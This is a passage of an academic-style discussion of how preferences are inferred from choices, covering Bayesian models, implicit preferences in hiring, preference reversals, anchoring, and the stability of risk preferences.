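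Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested adults in more detail. They gave students 47 cards, each showing an imaginary person's choice between bags of sweets, though a few cards showed only one bag. The chosen bag always contained a sweet called X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. A second group saw the same cards with the sweets replaced by electric shocks to different parts of the body, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

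The researchers compared these rankings with those of a Bayesian model, which adds up the values of the sweets in each bag, applies the logit rule, and infers the likely value of X from the choice. The researchers illustrate this with a simplified case in which each sweet is worth either 1 or 2, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Before seeing any choice, an observer would expect X to be worth 1.40.

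| Bag taken | Bags left behind | Expected value of X afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 1.40 |
| A and X | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A; B | 1.56 |

We can't tell from the first choice whether the person likes X, because she would have got X from either bag. In the second, she may have wanted A, or just two sweets instead of one. Taking X alone is better evidence that she likes X, and the evidence is stronger still when she has left two other bags behind.

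On the full set of cards, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, although the researchers had not adjusted the model to fit the answers. For sweets, both rankings had the same top card, which showed a person taking X alone over a bag of four other sweets. The rankings differed mainly on uninformative cards. In the model, a choice with only one bag on offer is no less informative than one in which every bag contains X. The students ranked the single bags lower, perhaps because it was obvious that nobody had chosen anything.

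According to a rival theory, people judge such choices by surface features, without reasoning about how the person decided. Jern and colleagues built a model of this kind with ten features, such as the number of sweets in the chosen bag and the number of bags left behind, and fitted their weights to the students' answers. For sweets, no subset of the features beat the Bayesian model. On cards left out of the fitting, the feature model averaged 0.77 and the Bayesian model 0.98.

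The result for shocks was less clear. A feature model with only two features beat the Bayesian model on the full set of cards, and a single feature described 21 of the 39 students better than the Bayesian model did. On unused cards the Bayesian model was ahead, by 0.90 to 0.69, but a version of the feature model that discouraged unnecessary features reached 0.88. Many people may use a simple rule when all the options are unpleasant. In an earlier report, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp suggest that the theories could also both be right, with people using surface features as a quick way to approximate the Bayesian answer.

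The Bayesian model can decide between conflicting clues, an advantage that doesn't depend on these correlations. Suppose Lee takes a bag of A and X and leaves two bags of two sweets each, while Rachel takes X alone and leaves two single sweets. Lee gave up more, but Rachel's choice points more directly to X. A list of features doesn't show which clue should count for more. The model predicts that Rachel's choice is slightly better evidence of liking X, and people who compared the two choices agreed.

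In another experiment, 30 people judged that someone who made the same choice repeatedly probably liked X more than someone who made it once. This judgment makes sense only if choices are noisy. A person who always took the best option would repeat her choice every time, so we would learn nothing new from the repetition.

All these choosers were imaginary, so the experiments show how people infer preferences, not whether those inferences are correct. The model would also make some mistakes. It adds up the values of items even when, like a disc and a disc player, they are worth far more together than apart. It also treats every forgone option as separate evidence. If a commuter drives instead of taking a red bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue, the model would infer a stronger preference for driving because she now appears to be turning down two alternatives.

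### How much evidence would be enough

Economists have proved theorems about when choices would determine a preference completely. Chambers and colleagues imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers Bob a long series of random pairs. She considers a certain class of possible preferences and picks the one that contradicts the fewest of his choices. As the number of pairs grows, her answer approaches Bob's true preference, provided that four main conditions hold:

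1. Bob's preference belongs to the class she is considering, and that class is suitably restricted.
2. He has no broad areas of indifference. Whenever he finds one option at least as good as another, some tiny change to the options would make him strictly prefer the first.
3. The pairs cover the whole range of options, leaving no region untested.
4. When he prefers one option in a pair, he chooses it more than half the time.

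Alice doesn't need to know how often Bob makes mistakes, and his preferences don't have to be transitive. But if the cyclist's preference is whatever she favours on average, the fourth condition rules out people like her, and observing more of her journeys would only make Alice more confident in the wrong answer.

The restriction in the first condition matters more than it seems to. Suppose Bob always takes the sweeter of two cups of tea, and every cup contains some sugar. His choices fit a liking for sugar, but they also fit a strange preference in which plain tea is as good as the sweetest cup and a cup with only a trace of sugar is the worst of all. If Alice offers him cups with less and less sugar, she narrows the range in which his liking could change this way, but she never eliminates the possibility. She has to rule it out in advance, for instance by assuming that Bob's liking for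 tea can't change so abruptly.

Utilities are harder to recover than preferences because many different sets of utilities can describe the same choices. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that utilities can be recovered for gambles over money. The proof relies on the expectation that people prefer more money to less. The waiter can't assume that a diner always prefers a quieter table, since the diner may like quiet up to a point and find an empty, silent room depressing.

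If the waiter described each table by its features and worked out the diner's preference among all possible tables, he would also know which of those features the diner responded to. But a real restaurant may have only a dozen tables, perhaps none of them dim, quiet and against a wall. The waiter can fill some of the gaps with assumptions, as he did when he supposed that only one feature mattered. He could also switch off the lamp in the corner and see whether the diner still sits there.

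## Preferences that show only in mixed comparisons

A guest whose choices of drinks go round in a circle may have made a slip, or her mood may have changed between offers. But some circles have a pattern that slips and moods explain badly, and that pattern can be evidence of what the chooser favours. Cunningham and de Quidt (2022) begin *Implicit Preferences* with a hiring manager who compares job candidates two at a time. Each candidate is a man or a woman with either an MBA or a PhD. When a man and a woman have the same qualification, the manager picks the woman, but when their qualifications differ, he picks the man.

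### Four choices in a circle

With four possible candidates, the manager's habit leads to these choices:

1. He picks the woman with an MBA over the man with an MBA.
2. He picks the man with an MBA over the woman with a PhD.
3. He picks the woman with a PhD over the man with a PhD.
4. He picks the man with a PhD over the woman with an MBA.

The fourth choice leads back to the woman he started with, so no ranking of the candidates fits all four choices. A preference for one qualification doesn't explain the cycle either, because he picks the candidate with the MBA in the second choice and the one with the PhD in the fourth. He picks the man both times. Cunningham and de Quidt conclude that the manager has an *explicit* preference for women, which decides the choice when the candidates differ only in gender, and an *implicit* preference for men, which prevails when they also differ in something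 else.

A circle of three choices would reveal less. Suppose he picks the woman with an MBA over the woman with a PhD, the woman with a PhD over the man with a PhD, and the man with a PhD over the woman with an MBA. He may have an implicit preference for men, for PhDs or for both.

Cunningham and de Quidt define an implicit preference as a preference for an attribute whose influence grows as that attribute is mixed with others. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the manager may be fully aware of his implicit preference.

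### How mixing tips the balance

In their model, the utility of an option x depends partly on the option z beside it:

u(x, z) = v(x) + Σ x<sub>i</sub> κ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>(x, z)

The first term, v(x), is the explicit value of x and is the same in every comparison. The sum runs over the attributes. For gender, x<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The manager's implicit preference, κ<sub>i</sub>, is 1 if it is for men, −1 if it is for women and 0 if he has none. Its influence, θ<sub>i</sub>, depends on the comparison.

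Suppose the manager gives women an explicit value of 3 and men 0, doesn't care about qualifications, and implicitly favours men. Let the influence of the implicit preference be 1 when only gender differs and 2 when the qualifications differ too.

| | Same qualification | Different qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the woman | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Utility of the man | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
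| Choice | Woman | Man |

The inference from choices to κ relies on two assumptions. The first, *equivalence*, is that the influence of an implicit preference depends only on which attributes the two options share, so it is the same in the manager's second and fourth choices. The second, *dilution*, is that this influence is at least as great when the options differ in further attributes. Dilution doesn't determine how much the influence grows, and it gives no way to compare a pair that differs in gender and qualification with one that differs in gender and university.

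The direction of the inferred preference depends on the dilution assumption. If mixing weakened implicit preferences instead, the same four choices would imply an implicit preference for women. The assumption therefore needs evidence beyond the choices themselves, which Cunningham and de Quidt look for in psychology.

Their main theorem states when a set of choices fits a proposed set of implicit preferences. One proposal might be that a person's only implicit preference is for men. The person's choices contradict it if they contain a circle in which every choice of a man over a woman can be paired with a choice of a woman over a man in a comparison where the preference should have had at least as much influence. A manager who picked men when only gender differed and women when qualifications differed too would fail this test. When a proposal includes several implicit preferences, the choices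 contradict it only if a single circle contradicts all of them.

Some circles of choices fit no implicit preferences, so the theory can be proved wrong. For example, a manager might prefer the woman among MBAs, the man among PhDs, the MBA among men and the PhD among women. The manager then favours each gender once and each degree once, in comparisons of exactly the same kind.

The lack of a circle is much weaker evidence. If the manager in the table also gave an MBA an extra value of 2, the woman with an MBA would beat the man with a PhD 3 to 2, and the circle would disappear even though his implicit preference had not changed. Researchers therefore need options that are nearly tied. For instance, they could give the candidate with the less valued degree more years of experience.

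Two rival explanations of the circle are less convincing. The manager might find mixed comparisons confusing, but confusion should make him pay less attention to gender, not reliably reverse his choice. Or he might prefer women but think that men tend to hold the better qualifications, and so choose whichever degree the man has. He would then have to treat being male as a bad sign about the candidate but a good sign about the candidate's degree, which Cunningham and de Quidt call a stretch.

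### A rule, a reputation or an association

Cunningham and de Quidt describe three kinds of manager who would make the four choices.

The first prefers men but follows a rule against choosing a man over an equally qualified woman. The rule may be his employer's or his own. It applies only when the candidates are equally qualified, so he can follow his preference when their qualifications differ.

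The second also prefers men but wants to appear fair. If he chose a man over a woman with the same degree, an observer would know why. When the degrees differ, the observer learns less about his view of women, so he has less reason to hide his preference. The observer may be his own later self, if he wants to keep thinking of himself as fair, but this works only if he has forgotten his motive by then.

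The third feels good about male candidates because of an association he is unaware of. He consciously believes that being a man is no advantage. When two candidates differ only in gender, he can tell that any difference in how he feels about them comes from gender, and he discounts it. When their degrees differ too, the feeling could be about the degree, so he discounts only part of it.

The four choices don't show which of the three managers made them. Only the third has a preference that is hidden from him when he chooses. He can report that he prefers this candidate to that one, but not that he does so partly because the candidate is a man. He would also deny having any general preference for men. The first two managers could report both if they were willing to. None of the three accounts explains the source of the manager's preference for men.

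The third account also fits the theory less well. Such an association is guaranteed to satisfy the dilution assumption only if the options have two attributes, or if at most one attribute carries a feeling that the chooser wants to correct. Real candidates differ in many ways, so a circle in choices among them is a poor test of unconscious associations.

Further choices could distinguish the three managers. Cunningham and de Quidt (2016), in *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice*, an earlier version of the theory, suggest several tests:

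- Make the choice private. The manager who worries about his reputation should pick men more often, while privacy should make no difference to the one with an unconscious association.
- Begin with a man and a woman who have the same degree. This comparison should alert the third manager to his feeling about men, so that he can correct for it in later choices. The second manager has nothing to learn from it.
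- Offer three candidates: a man with each degree and a woman with an MBA. The rule-follower can take the man with a PhD, since no woman there is his equal. If the woman has a PhD instead, he can switch to the man with an MBA. In the simplest version of the third account, the manager would not switch, because both sets tell him equally much about his own feelings.

### Choosing a film to avoid a neighbour

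Psychologists used the idea long before anyone had formalised it. In 1979 Snyder and colleagues invited people to watch a film in one of two booths. Each booth already had one person in it, and one of these people was in a wheelchair. By Cunningham and de Quidt's count, 18 of 24 participants joined the disabled person when both booths showed the same film, but only 8 of 24 did when the films were different. Snyder and colleagues concluded that people were avoiding the disabled person and disguising this as a preference between films.

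The figures don't establish this, though it may well be true. Each participant chose only once, so nobody's choices could form a circle. Someone who would rather sit with the disabled person but badly wants to see one of the films will go wherever that film is showing. The researchers varied which film went with which person, so about half of such choices would look like avoidance of the disabled person.

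A consistent ranking can agree with at most three of the four choices in a circle. People with consistent but different rankings can therefore, as a group, follow the circle in up to 75 per cent of their choices. Snyder's participants followed it in 75 per cent of the choices with the same film and 67 per cent of those with different films, an average of 71 per cent, so they could all have had consistent rankings.

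The limit is tighter if we assume that nobody's feelings about the two people depended on the film. When the films differed, the three-quarters who favoured the disabled person could then have sat elsewhere at most half the time, and the remaining quarter could always have done so. In a group of 24, at most 9 + 6 = 15 people would avoid the disabled person. Sixteen did, one more than the limit, which could easily be chance.

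### Giving to charity, with risk as an excuse

An experiment by the economist Christine Exley, published in 2016, comes closer to what the theory requires because each person made many choices. Exley first found the amount for charity that each participant slightly preferred to $10 for themselves. Participants then chose between sure payments and lotteries that paid either themselves or the charity. They accepted more risk when the lottery was for them and the sure payment was for charity, and less when it was the other way round. Exley interpreted this as participants using risk as an excuse not to give.

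Cunningham and de Quidt looked for circles in the choices of 86 of these people, at seven different odds of winning. In a selfish circle, a participant takes the money for themselves when only one of the two payments is risky, whichever one it is, even though they should choose the charity when both payments are certain. They found at least one selfish circle for 44 people, or 51 per cent.

That figure is weak evidence on its own, because someone who tossed a coin for every choice would produce at least one selfish circle in seven attempts about 61 per cent of the time. At each of the seven odds, a participant made four either-or choices, which can come out in 16 ways, and two of these count as selfish circles. Repeated circles are better evidence. Thirty-three people, or 38 per cent, produced two or more, compared with about 21 per cent expected from coin tosses.

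The result also depends on choices that Exley didn't ask participants to make, between sure payments to themselves and to charity at each of the amounts in the lottery questions. Cunningham and de Quidt filled in these answers by scaling the first comparison up or down, as Exley had done in her own analysis. Without that step, all the choices would fit an open preference for keeping the money. The design also gave people no way to show an implicit preference for generosity, so no participant's choices could form a generous circle as evidence against the selfish ones.

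The reanalysis also showed a pattern Exley had not looked for. When risk was mixed with the question of who would benefit, 26 of the 86 people became more cautious, 13 became bolder, and 8 did both at different odds. Most of those who shifted in only one direction showed just one circle, which is weak evidence about any one of them, but cautious circles were about twice as common as bold ones overall.

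### Welfare payments and names

The theory also applies when people assign an amount to each option. In a 2013 experiment by the political scientist Christopher DeSante, a representative sample of Americans could divide $1,500 between two welfare applicants, and any money they didn't give out went towards the government deficit. The applicants' names suggested that they were Black (Latoya and Keisha) or white (Laurie and Emily). Some participants saw two applicants of the same race, and others saw one of each.

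When someone gives Emily more than Keisha side by side, the unequal treatment is obvious. Someone who gives two white applicants generous amounts, or two black applicants small ones, could have many other reasons. Cunningham and de Quidt therefore expected an implicit preference for white applicants to produce a larger racial gap in payments between same-race pairs than within mixed pairs. Dilution alone doesn't yield this prediction, so they had to add an assumption about the attributes that all the applicants shared, such as being women.

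The gap was $71 wider in same-race pairs when participants knew nothing about the applicants' work ethic, and $66 wider when they knew something about it. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the first (p = 0.02), but the evidence for the second is weaker (p = 0.08). Each of the 753 participants in the reanalysis judged only one pair, so the result is an average and can't show which participants had the preference. The names may have suggested social class as well as race.

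### Employers paid to be right

Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, ran the first experiment designed around the theory. In a Berlin laboratory, 240 participants acted as employers and chose one person from each pair of candidates, all of whom had already completed a logic task. They earned €6 if they picked the better performer. They saw each candidate's gender and whether the candidate had a certificate for a good score in general knowledge or in a word puzzle. They could then give up each choice for 10 cents and let chance decide, to show that they thought the candidates equal.

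Employers hired the man in 57 per cent of choices between equally qualified candidates and 58 per cent of choices between candidates with different certificates, but these similar averages combined employers who behaved differently. When the certificates were the same, about 26 per cent of employers favoured men and 13 per cent favoured women. When the certificates differed, even the employers who had favoured women tended to hire the man. Barron and colleagues estimate that between 4 and 8 per cent of all employers discriminated against women only in mixed comparisons.

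This is an estimate for the group, because each employer chose only once between a man and a woman with different certificates. A woman who hired the man with the knowledge certificate may have done so because she thought knowledge was a better guide to logic. The evidence against her would be stronger if she had also hired a man with the word-puzzle certificate over a woman with the knowledge certificate. The researchers avoided asking for both choices because the second would have made their interest in gender obvious.

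The employers' choices may also reflect belief more than preference. Employers never met the candidates, and their decisions had no effect on them, so an employer who hired the man probably thought he had done better on the task. Men and women had done about equally well. Barron and colleagues also found signs that employers valued a certificate more highly after hiring a man who held it. If so, mixed comparisons let employers act on a stereotype and then explain the choice by the man's qualifications. A circle of choices shows that gender affects the chooser in two opposite ways, but it doesn't show whether the hidden influence is a preference or a belief.

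### Measuring associations by speed

Psychologists more often look for implicit attitudes with the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. In a common version, people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words and black faces share a key with unpleasant ones; in another, the pairing is reversed. Someone who is faster in the first round is supposed to associate white people more closely with pleasant things.

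The test is easy to use because it doesn't require people to choose anything, but for the same reason its score may not reflect a preference. A person may pair two ideas quickly because she has often seen them together, regardless of whom she would hire. Circles of choices are harder to find, but they consist of the decisions researchers want to explain.

Researchers still disagree about what the scores predict. In a 2013 review, Oswald and colleagues combined many studies of ethnic and racial discrimination and found that the test predicted behaviour poorly, and no better than simple questionnaires. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied in 2015 that even small effects matter when they act on many people, or on the same person many times. Both can be right, because a measure may help explain differences across a society yet be nearly useless for deciding whether a particular manager is biased.

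It is also unclear whether the test measures anything hidden from the person who takes it. In 2014 Hahn, Judd and colleagues asked people to predict their own results on tests about five social groups. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, and guesses about how people in general would respond could not fully explain that accuracy. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, these people had some awareness of their reactions. Their scores often differed from their stated attitudes, perhaps only because they noticed a feeling and didn't endorse it. Being asked for a prediction may also have drawn their attention to feelings they would otherwise have missed.

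These results count against treating every implicit attitude as unconscious. They don't rule out a case like the third manager's. He might predict his score correctly and later still believe he likes a candidate for having an MBA, when he likes the candidate for being male.

### Preferences people conceal on purpose

The economist Timur Kuran studies people who know what they want and pretend otherwise. He distinguishes a *private preference*, which a person would express if nobody put pressure on her, from the *public preference* she conveys to others. Someone who is happy with her government may still join a riot against it because staying at home looks dangerous. Her choice shows that she would rather riot than take that risk, but not that she wants a new government.

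The rioter's neighbours can't see her private preference, but it isn't hidden in the sense used here, because she could report it. She probably also knows its basis, and perhaps its source. The manager who worries about his reputation is in the same position. He differs mainly in having a second attribute, the degree, that he can use as an excuse.

A trustworthy promise of anonymity might therefore be enough to learn what the rioter wants. It would help less with the manager who has an unconscious association, because he could sincerely say that he hires on merit and still hire the man with the MBA.

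## One lasting preference or many formed on the spot

Cunningham and de Quidt's hiring manager favours women in some comparisons and men in others, but he might make the same four choices every year. Whether his preference is stable depends on whether stability means favouring the same gender in every comparison or making the same choice each time a comparison is repeated.

A preference is stable *over occasions* if the agent chooses the same way when the same options come up again in the same circumstances. It is stable *over circumstances* if the agent still tends to choose the same option when the setting changes, such as when the agent is in different company or is asked in a different way. It is stable *over years* if that tendency remains years later.

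Each kind of stability can exist without the others. A man on holiday orders the same cocktail every evening at the hotel bar but never in a restaurant, and by next summer he has lost interest in it. His preference is stable only across occasions. A student chooses tea over coffee about six times in ten wherever he is, then switches to coffee when he graduates. His preference is stable only across settings. For thirty years, a woman has chosen tea six times in ten at the office and four times in ten at home. Her preference is stable only across years.

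Patient B chose sugar water in 18 of 19 trials, which is good evidence that his preference was stable across occasions. The trials don't show whether it would last for years, and he showed no preference when the drinks came one at a time.

### Answers that depend on the question

Many psychologists think people often have no preference until somebody asks for one. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic introduces the idea with an old story about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches.

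His main evidence is the *preference reversal*, in which two ways of asking about the same options produce opposite answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated it on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using bets like these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips | +9 chips |
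| Long shot | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips | +9 chips |

People first chose which of two bets they would rather play, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88 per cent put a higher price on the long shot, as did 87 per cent of those who had chosen the bet more likely to win. People's choices therefore barely predicted which bet they would price higher.

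Such answers can be expensive. Suppose a man would rather play the likely bet than the long shot, but values the likely bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 14, and will buy or sell at those prices. An experimenter sells him the long shot for 14 chips, lets him swap it for the likely bet, and buys that back for 8. The man has lost six chips without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people stuck to their answers even when this happened to them.

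Two economists, Grether and Plott, set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals. They designed their experiment around 13 objections, including that people behave oddly in front of psychologists, and still found reversals. Reversals also persisted when other economists raised the stakes and used pairs in which one bet was better on average, so indifference between equally good bets can't be the whole explanation. The reversals disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have discovered what they preferred, or only learned to give consistent answers.

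Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later found that only 10 per cent of reversals came from circular preferences. Nearly two-thirds arose because people overpriced the long shot, naming a price they would rather have had than the bet itself. Slovic's explanation is that a price is a sum of money, so someone naming one focuses more on the cash prize. When the prizes were things like a restaurant dinner or a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

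People thus give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose between bets, and more weight to the size of the prize when they set a price. A woman who always chooses the likely bet but always prices the long shot higher is still predictable. She has two stable reactions that conflict, and an observer who has seen only one will be wrong about the other.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

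Reversals are visible because the answers conflict. *Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, describes a case that is harder to detect, in which a person's answers are consistent with each other but depend on an accidental influence.

In one experiment, researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. The answers could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered an average of $16.09. Psychologists call this effect of an irrelevant number *anchoring*.

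Yet over 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, and the highly rated wine more than the ordinary one. The anchor changed their preferences between a product and a sum of money, but not their preferences between similar products.

Ariely and colleagues think a first answer becomes a precedent for later ones. Suppose a student has no clear idea what wine is worth and happens to agree to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. She will then agree to pay $25 for the better bottle too, and price both at $25 or more. An economist who tested her answers for cycles would find none. But her consistency may come from remembering her earlier answers, so it isn't evidence that she had a ranking before she gave the first one.

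Experience with the options did not prevent the effect. In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second noise through headphones. Some considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and some for 50. The participants then named the payment they would want for hearing it for various lengths of time. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 for those who had considered 10 cents.

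The size of the effect on prices for ordinary goods is doubtful. The original experiment compared fifths of the students, each with only about 11 people. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure and found very weak anchoring for goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis's meta-analysis of 53 studies, *Anchoring in economics*, reports a moderate effect, smaller than early studies suggested. Another meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, found a large effect overall, but the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number.

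Small studies are part of the problem, because they tend to reach statistical significance only when they overestimate an effect. *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects* (Li, Weigel and colleagues, 2025) estimates that anchoring studies routinely have no more than a 30 per cent chance of detecting the effect. A random number can probably change a price, but a threefold difference is unlikely to be typical.

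It is also unclear how long a constructed preference lasts. Ariely and colleagues expect the first decision to shape similar ones afterwards. But Simon (2008) concludes that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, and that these preferences don't constrain later decisions. If Simon is right, a diner might talk himself into the fish tonight and be no more likely to order it next week.

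### Preferences nobody has triggered yet

Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, thinks psychologists have gone too far in claiming that people construct their preferences on the spot. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his argument, he objects that psychologists have often sacrificed realism by using methods that make construction as likely as possible. He thinks people also have many *inherent* preferences, which can lie dormant until something activates them. These should matter most when people experience a thing directly instead of comparing descriptions of it.

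A man might taste coriander for the first time at forty and hate it. He had no opinion about it to report the day before. But it is misleading to say he formed the dislike on the spot if he would have reacted the same way at thirty, in any dish, and however the waiter had described it.

If preferences are evaluations that people can consult, he had none at thirty, but if they are dispositions, as Guala thinks, he already had one. That preference was hidden in the strongest sense, because he could not have reported its existence, basis or source.

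*Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson, objects that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear and that constructed preferences can be stable. People can construct the same preference every time, just as a cook can make the same soup from scratch every week. The reply adds that context can also influence the experience itself, so even a first taste doesn't necessarily reveal an inherent preference.

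The reverse is possible too: something that lasts can produce preferences that change. In *Learning What to Want*, Srivastava and Schrater (2015) propose that people remember which options were acceptable in which contexts, and give more weight to memories of contexts that resemble the present one. If someone has met an option equally often in each context, its desirability is simply a weighted average:

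desirability = Σ (how often the option was acceptable in a context) × (how likely the present situation is to bring that context to mind)

Suppose a woman has found tea acceptable nine times in ten at work and two times in ten at home. For coffee, the figures are five in ten at work and eight in ten at home. If the menu in front of her brings work to mind with probability 0.8 and home with probability 0.2, tea scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 and coffee scores 0.56. If the probabilities are swapped, tea scores 0.34 and coffee 0.74. Her preference reverses, although her memories are the same. In this model, she doesn't need to have enjoyed either drink, or even to have thought it better than the other.

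Simonson and his critics therefore disagree more about what to call people's behaviour than about what people will do. For predicting a choice, it is more useful to know how much the circumstances can change before the choice changes.

### Averaging over many reactions

An observer first has to separate lasting tendencies from noise. In the 1960s the psychologist Walter Mischel pointed out that people's behaviour in one situation usually predicts little about their behaviour in another. In 1979 Seymour Epstein replied that psychologists had been looking at too few occasions. When people recorded their feelings and behaviour every day, a single day predicted another poorly, but the average over many days predicted the average over many other days well.

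The *Spearman–Brown formula* shows how quickly averages improve. Suppose a waiter wants to compare his customers by how much they favour the back of the café. Let r be the reliability of a single visit, which is the correlation, across customers, between their behaviour on one visit and on another. The reliability of an average over k visits is

r<sub>k</sub> = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, then 20 visits give 20 × 0.2 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4 / 4.8, or 0.83.

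| Visits | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.93 |

The formula follows from treating each reaction as the sum of a lasting tendency and some noise. If the total variation among customers on one visit is 1, lasting differences account for r of it and noise for 1 − r. Averaging over k visits doesn't change the lasting part but divides the noise part by k. The lasting share is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to the formula above.

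Averaging works only if the noise on one visit is unrelated to the noise on the next. If the waiter records all 20 visits in one cold week, when the draught from the door drives some customers to the back, his average will reliably measure who feels the cold rather than where each customer usually prefers to sit.

Reliability in this sense also depends on how much people differ from one another. Nearly everyone prefers sugar water to salt water, so a test of that preference would hardly distinguish one healthy person from another. Its reliability could be close to zero even if each person's preference were as firm as B's. Low reliability therefore doesn't prove that people lack a preference. Even when reliability is high, it doesn't show which feature of the options people respond to.

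### What an average can erase

Averaging behaviour across situations can also remove a stable pattern. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that people have characteristic *if-then profiles*, doing one thing if one situation arises and something else if another does. With a colleague, they recorded how children behaved in different situations at a summer camp. Two children could be equally aggressive overall but differ consistently in what provoked them, such as a warning from an adult or an approach from another child.

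Suppose three customers each visit the café as often alone as with friends. The table shows how often they sit at the back.

| | Alone | With friends | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Ben | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Clara | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A waiter who noticed who came in with Anna and Ben could predict their seats perfectly. If he looked only at the last column, he would conclude that none of the customers cared where they sat, and more visits would only make him surer of the misleading 50 per cent.

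He can avoid this by averaging separately for each situation, though he then needs more visits and has to guess which situations matter. The profile may also help him find the basis. If Anna sits at the back to read and at the front because her friends like to watch the street, she may care only about having a quiet place to read or pleasing her friends, not about the tables themselves.

### Risk: questionnaires against choices

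Researchers have compared the stability of stated and revealed preferences most thoroughly for risk. Economists have often trusted choices more than statements, because what people say has no consequences for them. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of three kinds. In some, people said how willing they were to take risks. In others, they reported how often they did risky things, such as smoking or gambling. The rest were laboratory tasks, mostly with real money, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. Six months later, 109 of the participants completed all the measures again.

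*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of attitudes to risk. Its reliability estimates come from a model that separates random error from real change over time, so they are not directly comparable with six-month correlations.

| | Frey and colleagues: correlation after six months | Bagaïni and colleagues: reliability | Bagaïni and colleagues: average correlation with measures of the same kind |
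|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky acts | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choices in laboratory tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Both studies found the laboratory choices least stable. Having too few questions doesn't explain this, because most of the self-reports in the meta-analysis consisted of one question, while most of the behavioural measures used several choices. Different kinds of measure also agreed poorly, with an average correlation between kinds of about 0.1 or less. Unreliable measures can't correlate strongly, but differences in reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed.

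These results count against the assumption that behaviour is always the better guide, but they don't show that people know their own attitudes to risk. Someone can be consistently wrong about herself because she repeats what she remembers saying last time, or because she has a fixed idea of herself as cautious. Frey and colleagues reply that self-reports also agree with other evidence. In research on impulsivity, self-reports correlate at about 0.5 with reports by people who know the person, while laboratory tasks correlate with those reports at only about 0.1.

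Self-reports may also have an unfair advantage over behavioural tasks. Someone who says she avoids risks may be summing up hundreds of occasions she remembers, whereas a balloon task records a few minutes of behaviour. If so, the comparison is partly between many reactions and a few, as Epstein would have pointed out. Reports of how often people do things show that real behaviour can be very stable. Their reliability was 0.91 for smoking and only 0.18 for unethical acts, though addiction may be part of the reason for the smoking figure.

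More choices might not make the laboratory tasks more stable, however. Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one score and found no substantial improvement in its stability over six months. A general score from all the measures was much more stable, at 0.85, but it reflected the self-reports and hardly any of the behaviour in the tasks. Pedroni (2017) found that people didn't consistently use the same strategy from one risk task to another, and suggests that they may construct their risk preferences during the task. If so, averaging over tasks would combine the results of different strategies rather than reveal a single underlying attitude.

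### Errors or a second preference

Anna's waiter could see whether she had friends with her, but often the observer doesn't know what changed between one choice and the next, and has only a record of choices that no single ranking fits. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, offers a way to decide whether such a record comes from one preference with some mistakes or from several preferences.

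An observer can explain any record perfectly by adding enough preferences, one for every odd choice if necessary. Liang therefore makes each extra preference pay for itself. The observer picks the number of preferences, k, that minimises

k + λε<sub>k</sub>

where ε<sub>k</sub> is the smallest number of choices that k preferences leave unexplained. An extra preference is worth adding only if it explains more than 1/λ further choices. Liang sets this threshold slightly above the number of mistakes the observer expects.

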